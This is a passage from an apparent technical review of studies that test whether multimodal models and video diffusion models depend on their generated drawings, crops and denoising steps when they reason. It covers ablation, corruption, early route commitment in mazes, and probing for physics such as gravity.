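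The dependence in *See2Think* comes almost entirely from the 3D scenes. Corrupting the images lowered average accuracy across the four models from 63.6% to 50.0% on those scenes, but by less than half a point on the 2D problems and on the real-world ones. Corruption changed 33% to 54% of all answers, depending on the model. Yan and colleagues do not report how often answers change between two runs with uncorrupted images, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation.

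The corruption was also unreliable. Human reviewers checked 120 corrupted images against five criteria, such as whether the change was relevant and made the image misleading, and only 68 met all five. On those 68 problems, the number of correct answers fell from 29 to 23. On another 26, whose images failed one criterion, it rose from 10 to 13. Better corruptions may therefore have a larger effect, but these samples are too small to establish its size.

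Poor rendering explains only part of the lack of benefit. A judge model scored how faithfully the editor carried out each key action, and the average was about 0.6 out of 1. In 3D scenes, when the score was 0, rendering corrected 6.4% of answers and turned 15.7% from right to wrong, compared with 8.5% and 8.2% when the score was 1. Even faithful images mostly repeated what the models could already get from the original image.

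### Changing the words or the crop

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, compared how much a model's answers depend on its written and visual reasoning steps. They tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models trained with reinforcement learning to zoom in on parts of an image, so the visual steps are crops rather than drawings.

The researchers altered the written steps by having GPT-4o insert a mistake that supported a wrong answer, and left the crops unchanged. They altered the visual steps by replacing each crop with a different part of the image, and kept the text. They also trained their own model, based on Pixel-Reasoner's method, with an extra reward for small crops that let another VLM answer the question. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

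| Model | Altered step | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Text | −13.1 | −13.3 | −9.0 |
| DeepEyes | Crop | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Text | −8.2 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Crop | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Trained with extra reward | Text | −17.8 | −17.8 | −16.9 |
| Trained with extra reward | Crop | −3.7 | −0.6 | −1.7 |

The p-value for DeepEyes on V* (0.69) implies that four of its 191 answers became wrong and two became right. Accuracy was therefore stable because few answers switched between right and wrong, whereas for LVR's latents many such changes cancelled out. Replacing the crops with noise, or masking the relevant object in them, had similarly small effects.

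Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore visual evidence. The wrong crops do show that the models rarely need the right crop, but the comparison with text is unfair because the altered text supported a wrong answer, while the wrong crops were usually just irrelevant. The comparison between CapImagine's descriptions and latents is unfair in the same way. The corrupted images in *See2Think* were meant to mislead, which may be one reason they had larger effects in 3D scenes.

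The extra reward made the model's answers depend more on the crops. On V*, replacing the crops changed seven answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right (p = 0.016), but the effect was not significant on either version of HR-Bench. Across models and tasks, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and how relevant or sufficient the crops were.

### Training the answer to use the drawing

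*How and What to Imagine?* provides the clearest test of whether a model uses the images it draws. Yang and colleagues trained BAGEL on 7,921 questions about synthetic rooms. Each question came with two overlapping views of a room, and the model had to draw an intermediate image, such as a panorama joining the two views, before answering.

Ordinary fine-tuning can leave the drawing decorative for the same reason that it can leave latent tokens unused: the model can learn to draw the panorama and to answer from the two views as separate tasks. View Dropout makes the direct route less useful during training, much as masking does for latent tokens:

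1. For each example, the researchers choose one of the two views at random and a rectangle covering half of it.
2. They stop the answer tokens from attending to that rectangle. BAGEL represents each view with two sets of tokens, one for understanding and one for generation, so they block both.
3. The tokens of the drawing can still attend to both complete views, so the panorama can supply what the answer tokens are missing.
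4. The blocking begins after 500 training steps and becomes more frequent over the next 1,500, which gives the model time to learn to draw first.

This blocks only part of the direct route, because other tokens, including those for the rest of the same view, can still pick up information from the hidden rectangle and pass it to the answer.

With panoramas, View Dropout raised average accuracy on five benchmarks outside the training domain from 37.6% to 40.0% (p = 0.018). A model trained to answer without drawing scored 35.1%. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, BLINK's multi-view questions, and accuracy on MindCube fell by 2.8 points. On new questions about synthetic rooms, average accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.0%.

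The result also depends on how the masking works. Yang and colleagues tried six other versions, which hid more or less of the view, scattered patches or parts of both views, or started the masking immediately. All six scored below the model trained without masking. The version they adopted had the highest accuracy on the same five benchmarks, so its advantage there is probably somewhat inflated. However, the same masking pattern also improved results with two other types of drawing, by 0.7 and 0.9 points, and raised SenseNova-U1's accuracy from 34.2% to 36.7%, compared with 35.1% before any of this training.

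To test whether the answer depends on the drawing, the researchers let each model draw its panorama and then stopped the answer tokens from attending to it. This hardly affected the model with ordinary training. The model trained with View Dropout lost more accuracy on three of the four benchmarks tested. On MMSI, a benchmark with several images per question, the loss was concentrated in questions that require visual comparison, where accuracy fell by 10.1 points (p = 0.025). The researchers tested six categories of question, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value this low about 14% of the time.

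These results suggest that View Dropout makes some answers depend on having the drawing. But hiding the drawing is an ablation, so it does not show that the answers depend on the drawing's content. Replacing the drawing with a panorama of another room would test that.

The attention a drawing receives is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it. In the model with ordinary training, 63.6% of the attention from answer tokens to images went to the drawing, yet hiding the drawing made little difference. With View Dropout, the share was only slightly higher, at 65.2%.

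### Swapping in wrong and correct pictures

*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of extra picture on planning puzzles. The kind that helped was a copy of the puzzle with a grid and coordinates added. The table shows the percentage of easy mazes that two ordinary VLMs each solved.

| Extra picture | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-Plus |
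|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| Noise | 8.3 | 60.0 |
| Picture from another maze | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| Grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| Correct grid | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Here Qwen3.6-Plus both depended on the extra picture and benefited from it. A picture of the wrong maze hurt the model's performance much more than noise did, which suggests that the model followed the maze in the extra picture. Testing only noise would have greatly underestimated how much the model depended on the picture.

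Unified models had mixed results when they drew their own grids. BAGEL solved 5% of the easy mazes with text alone, none with its own grid and 15% with a correct one. LongCat-Next solved 10% with text alone, 20% with its own grid and 60% with a correct one. For Nano Banana 2, the figures were 35%, 55% and 85%. LongCat-Next and Nano Banana 2 can evidently use an accurate grid, so drawing better ones would help them.

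Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for unified models is understanding pictures rather than drawing them, because correct pictures brought little improvement in most of their comparisons. But many of the open models scored zero on these puzzles with either kind of picture, so their scores can't show whether they would use correct pictures on problems easy enough for them.

Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by using 500 spatial questions on which BAGEL, without further training, scored 47.4% with written reasoning. Forcing it to draw lowered accuracy to 41.2%, and replacing its drawing with the correct image raised accuracy only to 42.0%. BAGEL may still have depended on the picture, but the experiment did not test whether a deliberately wrong one would mislead it.

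In another version of the puzzles, the model chose one move at a time and drew the result after each. Replacing these pictures with noise also helped expose a false gain, because ordinary VLMs sometimes kept much of their accuracy. Zhu and colleagues traced this to the test procedure, which stopped after the number of moves in the shortest solution. When the models had to decide when to stop, Show-o2's accuracy on easy parking puzzles fell from 56.6% to zero.

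In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an image from the effect of the text requesting it. They had Qwen3-VL-8B write a hint describing a helpful image, then kept the hint fixed while changing the image. On the V* benchmark, the model scored 60.2% with the hint alone, 58.6% with a second copy of the original image and 49.7% with an image from a separate generator. The generated image caused 28 errors and corrected 8, so the model clearly used it. When the hint asked for a close-up, the model answered 31 of 43 questions correctly with a real crop and 22 with a generated close-up.

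Extra pictures can also lower accuracy when the text already contains what they show. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) kept the written reasoning the same and removed the pictures between its steps. On a counting task, this lowered accuracy from 64% to 56% when there were three pictures, but raised it from 60% to 66% when there were seven.

### Whether a drawing works anything out

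A drawing is most likely to add new information when the question is about a scene the original image does not show. Yu and colleagues found consistent gains on only one of ten tasks, which asks whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy on that task rose in 12 of 13 combinations of VLM and image generator, and by 25.7 points when BAGEL drew its own images. For Janus-Pro, another unified model, accuracy fell by 9.5 points.

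Much of this improvement may have come from planning the picture in words rather than from the picture itself. In the experiment with fixed hints, adding the generated image raised accuracy on this task by only 1.9 points over the hint alone (95% confidence interval −5.7 to 8.6).

The panoramas allow a more direct check, because a separate model can act as the decoder. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B two views of a room and tested whether adding a panorama helped it answer 720 questions. A correct panorama raised accuracy from 56.7% to 67.5%, but one drawn by BAGEL after View Dropout left it at 56.7%.

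That average combines opposite effects. BAGEL's panoramas lowered accuracy by 13.7 points on questions about which object appears in both views, but raised it by 6.7 points on questions about the direction of an object that one view does not show. The second result is the best sign here that a drawing makes a spatial relation easier to extract than from the original images. However, the net gain was about 12 questions, and the experiment did not include panoramas of the wrong room to check whether the gain came from what BAGEL had drawn.

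## Whether video diffusion models reason across denoising steps

A video generator can solve a maze by producing a clip in which a figure walks to the exit. In 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues proposed that such models reason from frame to frame, which is known as chain-of-frames. But many of these models generate all the frames together, over repeated denoising steps. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, March 2026) argues that the reasoning happens mainly across those steps, and calls this chain-of-steps. Its most striking evidence is that early steps seem to show several candidate solutions, which then narrow to one. However, a model that did no searching would produce much the same pattern, and other experiments suggest that the first few steps largely settle a maze route.

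### Flow matching and the clean-sample estimate

The models in these studies learn by flow matching, which trains a network to tell video from noise:

1. Take a finished training video x₀, in a compressed form that covers all its frames, and random noise ε of the same size.
2. Choose a noise level t between 0 and 1 and mix the two: xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε.
3. Give the network the mixture, the noise level and the conditions c, usually a first frame and a text prompt. Train it to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the video to the noise, with squared error as the loss.

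To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves the state a short distance Δ against the predicted direction v:

new state = xₜ − Δ · v(xₜ, t, c).

Each step updates every frame, and attention lets frames exchange information in both directions, so no frame is finished before the others.

The same prediction also gives the clean-sample estimate:

x̂₀ = xₜ − t · v(xₜ, t, c).

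This estimate would equal x₀ if v were exactly ε − x₀. Researchers decode it into a video to see what the model currently predicts. Like the logit lens, this readout skips the rest of the computation, replacing the remaining steps with a single straight-line step. Researchers can also train probes to read properties such as speed or gravity from the states.

### Why two routes can appear without any search

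The prediction that minimises squared error is an average. *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses this fact for denoisers in general, and for flow matching it takes only a line of algebra. Rearranging the mixture in step 2 gives ε − x₀ = (xₜ − x₀)/t. Averaging over all the videos that could have produced xₜ, the best possible prediction is

v = (xₜ − E[x₀ | xₜ, c]) / t, and therefore x̂₀ = E[x₀ | xₜ, c].

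An ideal denoiser's estimate is thus the average of all finished videos compatible with the current noisy state, weighted by their probability. If the set of videos is finite, the estimate is a weighted average of those videos. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) uses this form.

Suppose a maze has two equally likely routes, and A and B are the finished videos that show them. If w is the probability of A given the current state, the ideal estimate is

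x̂₀ = wA + (1 − w)B.

At t = 1 the state is pure noise and carries no trace of either video, so w is one half and the estimate shows both routes faintly. As t falls, w depends on which video the state resembles more:

log(w / (1 − w)) = (‖xₜ − (1 − t)B‖² − ‖xₜ − (1 − t)A‖²) / 2t².

The table follows one run whose starting noise leans towards A by 0.67 units, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise in any single direction. A and B are 4 units apart. The last column describes re-noising, an intervention in which an experimenter keeps the clean-sample estimate, mixes it with fresh noise at the same level and lets the model continue.

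| Noise level t | Share of A in the estimate | Share of B | Chance that the run still ends in A after re-noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 42% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 16% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 97% | 3% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 98% |

The denoiser in this example only compares the state with two stored videos and does no search, yet the display goes from two faint routes to one clear route. Without fresh noise, the starting noise determines the route before the first step, because a state that starts on A's side never crosses to B's. At a noise level of 0.9, the route is therefore already certain without intervention, but the estimate barely shows which route it will be, and re-noising would change the route almost half the time.

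A real model has to find the routes in a new maze. But it could do this in a single pass through the network, and the display would look the same.

Puzzles with only one right answer are more informative. An ideal denoiser would show that answer from the first step, because no other finished video fits the puzzle. If a wrong candidate appears beside the right one, the network has not yet ruled it out, and later steps may help do so. But those steps may instead only reveal which candidate the starting noise favoured.

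### Several candidates in the early steps

Wang and colleagues mostly studied VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open video model Wan2.2 further trained on puzzles from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026). In their examples, early estimates show a robot taking two routes through a maze, a plant moving to four different shelves, and an L-shaped object in several orientations at once. They inspected 200 examples by hand, and 72% of them showed several candidate solutions at some stage. The others were mostly simpler tasks in which the estimate went directly to a solution.

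Wang and colleagues argue that the candidates are coherent and fit the task, unlike ordinary diffusion artefacts such as blur and ghosting, which generally lack a clear meaning. They also counted the distinct candidates at each step and found more in the reasoning-trained model than in general video models.

This reply addresses random blur but not averaging. An average of finished videos has coherent, task-relevant parts because each video in it is a possible solution. Training on puzzles would also increase the number of visible candidates without any search, because it makes videos of plausible moves more likely and irrelevant ones less likely.

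Averaging also complicates the claim that these models correct their own mistakes. In one example, the first step shows a rotated group with the wrong number of cubes, and later steps show the right number. But an average can violate a constraint that every video in it satisfies. *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* gives a mathematical case in which each possible state satisfies an equation but their mean does not. Overlaying several correct arrangements of cubes could likewise produce the wrong count.

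The best examples for chain-of-steps have a single right answer. In one, the model first circles two diamonds and then keeps only the correct one. But a few such cases don't show that later steps favour correct candidates, because a model that dropped a diamond at random would sometimes keep the right one.

*VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kinds of display in a newer video model and in the unified model SenseNova-U1. This extends the observation to image generation, but the evidence is again visual, and several of the researchers also worked on the original study. An ideal image denoiser would also produce such overlays.

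Xu and colleagues also report a case in which reinforcement learning seems to have made a model revise its answer later in denoising. The task was to complete a sequence of colours, and the correct answer was pink. Before this training, the model settled on blue within the first few of its 30 steps. Afterwards, it began with purple, changed at step 6 and ended with pink. They call this self-correction, but purple is roughly the colour of a mixture of blue and pink, so the first answer may have been an average of the two.

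### Noise at one step and noise in one frame

Wang and colleagues also intervened on the states by replacing frames with random noise. When they replaced all frames at a single denoising step, the model's score on VBVR-Bench, the benchmark from the puzzle suite, fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. It fell much less when they replaced one frame at every step. They conclude that the reasoning depends more on the sequence of steps than on the sequence of frames.

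Noising all frames at one step destroys more information than noising one frame. Each step receives only the current state, the first frame and the prompt, so noising all frames erases everything the run has produced so far. Noising one frame leaves the others intact, and the model can fill the gap because neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical. A caption in the paper also notes that noise at a step is the heavier corruption.

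The same asymmetry would appear in a model that did no reasoning. If a generator had memorised a cartoon and reproduced it over 50 steps, erasing the whole cartoon at step 25 would ruin it, while erasing one frame would do little harm. The noised runs' low score also suggests general damage, because it is below the 0.371 that Wan2.2 scores on this benchmark without any training on the puzzles.

A fairer comparison would remove a similar amount of information across frames and across denoising steps. An experimenter could noise a block of frames long enough to contain the whole decisive part of the motion. For steps, re-noising the state would disrupt the model less than replacing it with pure noise, because the model would still receive the mixture of signal and noise it was trained to handle at that step.

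Two other results from the same study make the contrast between steps and frames less clear. When Wang and colleagues used a model that generates in 4 steps instead of 50, the score fell from 0.685 to 0.605. The 4-step model also ran its reasoning adapter (the added weights learned from the puzzles) at half strength, which may explain part of the drop. The score fell further, to 0.581, when they adapted the model to produce a single image instead of about 100 frames. They interpret the frames as a workspace for the denoising process. But the model evidently keeps most of its ability with far fewer steps, perhaps because each step can accomplish more.

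### Layer swaps and averaged seeds

Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find out which layers matter within a step. They took two runs with different objects, such as a cat and a bicycle, on a blank background, and copied the representation at one layer from one run into the other at the first denoising step. Across ten pairs of objects and five random seeds, copying the representation at a middle layer was the most likely to change which object the model picked out.

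This shows that those layers can determine the choice of object. It is little evidence of reasoning as defined here, because telling a cat from a bicycle is recognition. It also covers only the first step, so it can't show whether anything develops across steps. A maze version would keep the objects the same and change which corridor is open.

The low success of swaps in the final layers also needs an explanation. If a swap replaced the complete state after the last layer, that step's output would match the donor run's. The experiment may have replaced only part of the state, or later, unaltered steps may have restored the original object. Either possibility would affect how to interpret the peak in the middle layers.

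The last piece of evidence comes from an ensemble experiment, in which the researchers started the model from three different noise seeds, averaged the internal states of layers 20 to 29 during the first denoising step, and then generated a video. The score rose from 0.685 to 0.716. Averaging layers 0 to 9 gave 0.688, and averaging all layers gave 0.690.

They see this as evidence that the model explores several paths early on. The result suggests that the first step influences the quality of the answer, but the score does not rise steadily with the number of seeds. Two seeds gave 0.688, four gave 0.729 and six gave 0.675, which is below the score without an ensemble. Averaging may also help for a simpler reason, by cancelling features specific to one seed and leaving those that come from the puzzle. Averaging runs that had all settled on the same route would help separate the two explanations,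 because it should bring no benefit if the ensemble works by combining different paths.

### Early commitment in mazes

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) studied the clean-sample estimate in a more controlled task, where an elf has to reach a gift on a grid without entering frozen lakes. They used Wan2.2-14B with 40 denoising steps and HunyuanVideo-1.5 with 8, and trained neither model on mazes.

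For each estimate, Newman and colleagues counted how much movement occurred in every grid cell over the whole clip, then used cosine similarity to compare this map with the one for the finished video. On 163 mazes of 4 × 4 cells, the average similarity for Wan2.2 was already 93% at step 5. Finished videos from different seeds were only about 32% similar, so the early estimates contained much of the eventual route. They call this early plan commitment. The 93% figure is not the share of routes that were final, and the map ignores the order in which the elf visits the cells.

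They also used re-noising to test whether the estimate carries the route or the remaining noise can still change it. The new routes differed from the original by at most 25%, compared with 68% between different seeds. The route was therefore mostly fixed, although in the most changeable cases more than a third of the usual variation between seeds remained. Routes changed more at earlier steps and on larger mazes.

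These results are consistent with a model that works out a route in its first few denoising steps and renders it in the rest. HunyuanVideo settled on a route within the first 10–15% of the schedule, or about one step out of eight. That leaves little room for a search that spans many steps.

But early commitment is also what an ideal denoiser would display. Wan2.2's schedule spends many steps at high noise levels. With the setting that Newman and colleagues used, and the usual formula for it, the noise level after 5 of 40 steps is still

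5 × 0.875 / (1 + 4 × 0.875) = 0.97.

In the two-route example, the estimate would still be nearly an even mixture at this level. But real videos differ in many thousands of numbers. If A and B were 200 units apart instead of 4, the ideal estimate at this level would typically be more than 99% one route, and re-noising would almost never change it. The experiments therefore show when the route becomes fixed, but not how the model found it.

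Newman and colleagues used early commitment to select seeds. They ran many seeds for a few steps, scored each early route by its progress towards the gift and the time it spent in lakes, and finished only the best. They could screen 73 seeds with the computation needed for 10 complete videos. On 4 × 4 mazes, the top two seeds succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for seeds chosen at random. The early estimate thus predicts success, although the scoring program must also be given the positions of the lakes and the gift. For larger mazes, screening worked better after 10 or 15 steps. This could mean that the model does more work on hard mazes, or only that a long, thin route takes longer to become visible.

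If the model compares candidate routes and drops the invalid ones, it should handle a short detour well. Newman and colleagues tested this with four mazes in which the gift was one cell from the elf but a lake blocked the direct path. A valid route took only four or five moves, which is within the model's usual range, yet only 6% of seeds produced one. The most common failure was to go straight through the lake. Four mazes are a small sample, but later denoising steps evidently did not correct most of the bad early choices.

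Wang and colleagues seem to place the decisive steps much later. They measured how strongly noise at each step changed later states, and the effect peaked around steps 20 to 30. They explain that noise at that point disrupts an answer that is almost settled.

The two findings can both be true, because sensitivity to noise does not show when a model makes a decision. A route fixed at step 5 still has to remain in the state until the end, and noise that erases it at step 25 leaves the model fewer steps to rebuild it than earlier noise would. Noise at the start only replaces one random seed with another. This explains why sensitivity would rise during the first half of generation, but not why it fell after step 30, when the model has even less time to recover. The studies also used different tasks, and Wang and colleagues' model had been trained on reasoning puzzles. *Learning via Self-Consistency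 for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) likewise reads answers from early estimates, on the grounds that the spatial layout forms early and later steps refine appearance.

### Long chains of dependent steps

In the maze experiments, success depended on the length of the route and hardly at all on the number of lakes. Wan2.2 reliably solved routes of up to 9 moves, but its success rate fell below 10% beyond 12. Newman and colleagues suggest that the clip is too short for the elf to finish. When they generated several clips in sequence, each starting from the previous clip's last frame, success on routes of 10 to 13 moves rose from 7% to 67%. This gain includes the benefit of screening seeds, and the method used up to three times as much computation.

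A shortage of frames can't fully explain such limits. In *Memento*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on six tasks, including sums, dice rotations and mazes with waypoints. They kept the clip at 193 frames while varying the number of dependent steps. With four steps, generating a single clip succeeded 16% of the time on average. Success rose to 66% when the model generated one short clip per step and wrote its intermediate results, such as a running total, into the picture. Neither change was enough by itself, with success at 12% for separate clips without written results and 18% for a single clip with them. With eight steps, the single clip succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 54% for both changes together.

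*The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) used videos of bouncing balls to test whether more denoising steps help with longer problems, as they should if they work like the steps of a written argument. Errors grew with the length of the video when five balls collided with one another, but hardly grew with a single ball, whose position at any moment follows from a formula. More denoising steps helped up to about 50, but going to 100 or 200 gave no consistent benefit. Adding layers to the network or generating frames in order helped much more.

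Diaz Chao and colleagues explain this with the same property of the ideal denoiser. If the starting frames allow only one future, the average of all compatible videos is that future at every noise level. One pass of the ideal denoiser would then give the complete answer, and further passes would add no computation. The proof assumes an ideal denoiser, and an imperfect one could still benefit from several passes. But the experiment suggests that in practice extra passes soon stop helping.

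Whether a model reasons across denoising steps or across frames also depends on how it generates video. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (*ViDecide*, November 2026) trained versions of one video model on the same puzzles. One version generated all frames of the compressed video jointly. Two others generated them in order, one frame at a time or in chunks of eight, and learned to mark the end of a solution. In FlowFree, the player connects coloured dots until the paths fill the board, and in Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets. A video counted as correct only if it reached the goal and every move was legal. The table gives success rates in per cent.

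| Generation | FlowFree | Sokoban | Six planning tasks | Robot block tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames jointly | 1.1 | 50.8 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| Chunks of eight | 28.5 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 73.9 |
| One frame at a time | 77.9 | 83.0 | 74.8 | 70.1 |

The models that generate frames or chunks in order used only five denoising steps for each one. On the puzzles, they evidently gain from building each frame on finished earlier ones, which is close to the original chain-of-frames idea. Learning when to stop may explain part of their lead over joint generation, but the chunked version also learned when to stop and did much worse on FlowFree than the frame-by-frame version. Chunks worked slightly better on the robot task, probably because moving one block takes many frames.

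Zhang and colleagues also tested hybrids. The method from *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026), which plans key frames before filling in detail, reached 11.6% on FlowFree. Another hybrid, which starts by generating in order and then switches to joint denoising, reached 68.1%.

This comparison excludes ordinary mazes because every method solved more than 98% of them after training. A trained model can generate a whole maze route at once, but joint generation almost never solved FlowFree. Early commitment in mazes may therefore be weak evidence about puzzles in which each move changes what is possible next.

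The frame-by-frame model also solved more FlowFree boards when training put extra emphasis on high noise levels (77.9%, compared with 46.8% without it). At low noise levels, the network can read the next move from the noisy frame, but at high levels it has to work out the move from the earlier frames. This fits the finding that early steps settle the answer, and it suggests that the network can learn to do much of the computation in a single pass.

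### How to tell search from display

A search across steps should improve the answer, whereas displaying a route that is already fixed only makes it clearer. Counting candidates can't distinguish the two, because the number falls in both cases. Measuring the correct route's share of the estimate, averaged over many seeds, would be more informative. With an ideal denoiser, this share can rise or fall in a single run, but its average over all runs stays the same at every step and equals the share of finished videos that take that route. In the two-route example, half of the seeds move towards A and half towards B, so A's average share is always 50%. If the average share of the correct route rose from 50% to 90% during generation, later steps would be correcting the model's first guesses. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Newman and colleagues report this measurement.

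If two runs use the same maze and prompt but different seeds, and denoising adds no noise, copying the whole state from one run to the other would only reproduce the first run's video, much as full-sequence patching does in VLMs. Changing the maze or the candidates partway through denoising would be a better test.

| Test | Later steps still evaluate routes | Later steps only display a fixed route |
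|---|---|---|
| Average share of the correct route over many seeds | Rises | Stays constant |
| Close a wall on the leading route after a few steps | The figure takes another route | The figure walks through the wall |
| Add a faint dead-end route as strong as the correct one, then re-noise | The dead end usually disappears | The figure takes the dead end about half the time |

A model that takes another route after a wall closes might solve the changed maze in a single pass, so rerouting alone would not prove that the search spans several denoising steps. An experimenter could check this by varying the number of passes left after the change while keeping the noise level the same. If one pass is enough for both short and long detours, the search happens within the network's layers, but if longer detours need more passes, the model is building its solution across denoising steps.

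## Physical quantities inside video diffusion models

The strength of gravity has to be worked out from how an object's motion changes over several frames, so inferring it counts as visual reasoning as defined here. In 2026, several groups trained probes to read gravity, speed and physical plausibility from the internal states of video diffusion models. The probes often succeeded, and two of the groups concluded that the models construct physical information their input doesn't provide. The decoding results are strong, but the evidence that the input lacks this information is much weaker. Of the quantities measured, researchers have steered only the direction in which a ball rolls.

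### Probing a generator on a video with known physics

A probe needs labelled examples, but a video generated by a model has no true value of gravity to use as a label. Researchers therefore start from an existing video with known physics and try to recreate the states the model would pass through while generating it.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, do this by mixing the compressed video with random noise, as in flow-matching training, and running the network once. The network handles such mixtures well because it was trained on them. But if the sampler continued from a mixture, it might produce a different video, especially at high noise levels, just as re-noising can change a maze route. The probe then has to predict the physics of the original video from a state that might not lead to it. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their states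 are not on the model's own sampling path.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, run the sampler backwards instead. To reverse a generation step exactly, they would need the network's predicted direction v at the noisier state, which is the state they are trying to find. They use the prediction at the current state, x(t), instead:

x(t + Δ) ≈ x(t) + Δ · v(x(t), t).

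This assumes that the predicted direction hardly changes within a step. Esmati and colleagues prove that the total error is at most about MΔ(e^L − 1)/L, where Δ is the step size, M measures how fast the direction changes along the path, and L measures how strongly it responds to changes in the state. The error therefore approaches zero as the steps get smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee a small error for any practical number of steps. If L were 10, for example, the factor (e^L − 1)/L would be about 2,200.

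Esmati and colleagues checked the recovered noise by generating videos from it, which reproduced the originals with minor artefacts. This check can miss important errors. When they used 20 steps instead of 100, the videos still looked faithful, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path. Large steps may also lead to states that the network handles badly. In image models, *There and Back Again* (2024) found that inversion errors are larger in plain areas, where they build up mostly in the first 10% of steps, and that they leave patterns in the recovered noise.

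"Noise level" also means different things in the two methods. Adding random noise destroys information about the video, whereas a good inversion keeps nearly all of it, because the recovered noise can regenerate the video. Esmati and colleagues found that plausibility stayed readable from almost pure noise to almost clean video. This doesn't show that a model determines the physics early in generation, because even their noisiest states still encode nearly all of the video.

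### Speed, gravity and launch angle

Kneifl and colleagues used a physics simulator to render 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a rolling ball, two colliding balls, and a ball flying through the air under gravity that varied between videos. They tested the image-to-video versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, giving each model the clean first frame and an empty prompt.

Their probes used ridge regression, a linear prediction with a penalty on large weights. They scored the probes on held-out videos with

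R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. Each probe took as input the average state of the tokens in a disk around the ball, about 1–2% of all tokens. Probes refitted after the labels were shuffled across videos had a mean R² of −0.056, so having many adjustable weights was not enough for a probe to succeed.

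They also applied the same kind of probe to the model's input, which is the noisy video combined with the clean first frame. The table gives R² for the activations, averaged over ten layers, with the score for the input in parentheses. Signal and noise had equal power. The approach angle is the angle between the two balls' directions before they collide.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
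|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Approach angle | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

The gap between activations and input shrinks for speed as the input becomes cleaner, but for gravity and launch angle it is still between 0.40 and 0.69 in every model at the lowest noise level tested.

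A probe might infer the ball's motion from the position of the disk around it, because Kneifl and colleagues placed the disk using the ball's true path, and a token's state may reveal where in the picture the token is. To test this, they moved a disk of the same size along a mirrored path away from the ball. Probes could still partly read directional quantities from this disk, so its position probably does reveal some information. But the disk on the ball was substantially more informative, and a disk fixed at the mirrored starting point was much less informative than either. The states near the ball therefore contain more than the position of the disk.

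The probes also predicted gravity from a single frame's activations, with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the same frame of the clean compressed video. This suggests that the model combines information from several frames and stores the result near the ball. Part of the score may reflect the ball's height, because a ball under stronger gravity is lower on average. In the ranges Kneifl and colleagues sampled, height alone would predict gravity with an R² of about 0.21 halfway through the clip and 0.53 at the end. The highest scores exceed both values, but the lowest exceed only the first.

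In the collision videos, frames from before the impact also contained information about a ball's speed afterwards. Kneifl and colleagues call this anticipation, but the model does not have to predict anything, because it receives a noisy version of the whole clip, including the frames after the impact.

The probes also worked in new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the ball with a can, changed the floor or the camera angle, or added more balls. They then used ten videos to adjust only the scale and offset of each prediction. The median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. These tests covered quantities such as speed, direction and momentum, but not gravity or launch angle, for which the claim of construction is strongest.

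### Telling possible videos from impossible ones

Esmati and colleagues mainly tested a yes/no property, whether a video is physically possible. The two benchmarks they used, IntPhys and InfLevel, pair ordinary scenes with impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. At the midpoint of the inverted path, linear probes on the smallest Wan model classified 81.27% of videos correctly, averaged over layers and types of scene. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a video encoder trained to predict missing parts of a video, reached 71.36%. Probes on the compressed videos that enter the diffusion model were at chance, 50%.

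On the harder IntPhys 2 benchmark, every model scored between roughly 55% and 68%, and the diffusion models did about as well as the encoders. The ranking is also disputed. According to Kneifl and colleagues, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that V-JEPA represents plausibility best. That study also probed videos with disturbed timing to check whether its probes relied on static visual cues.

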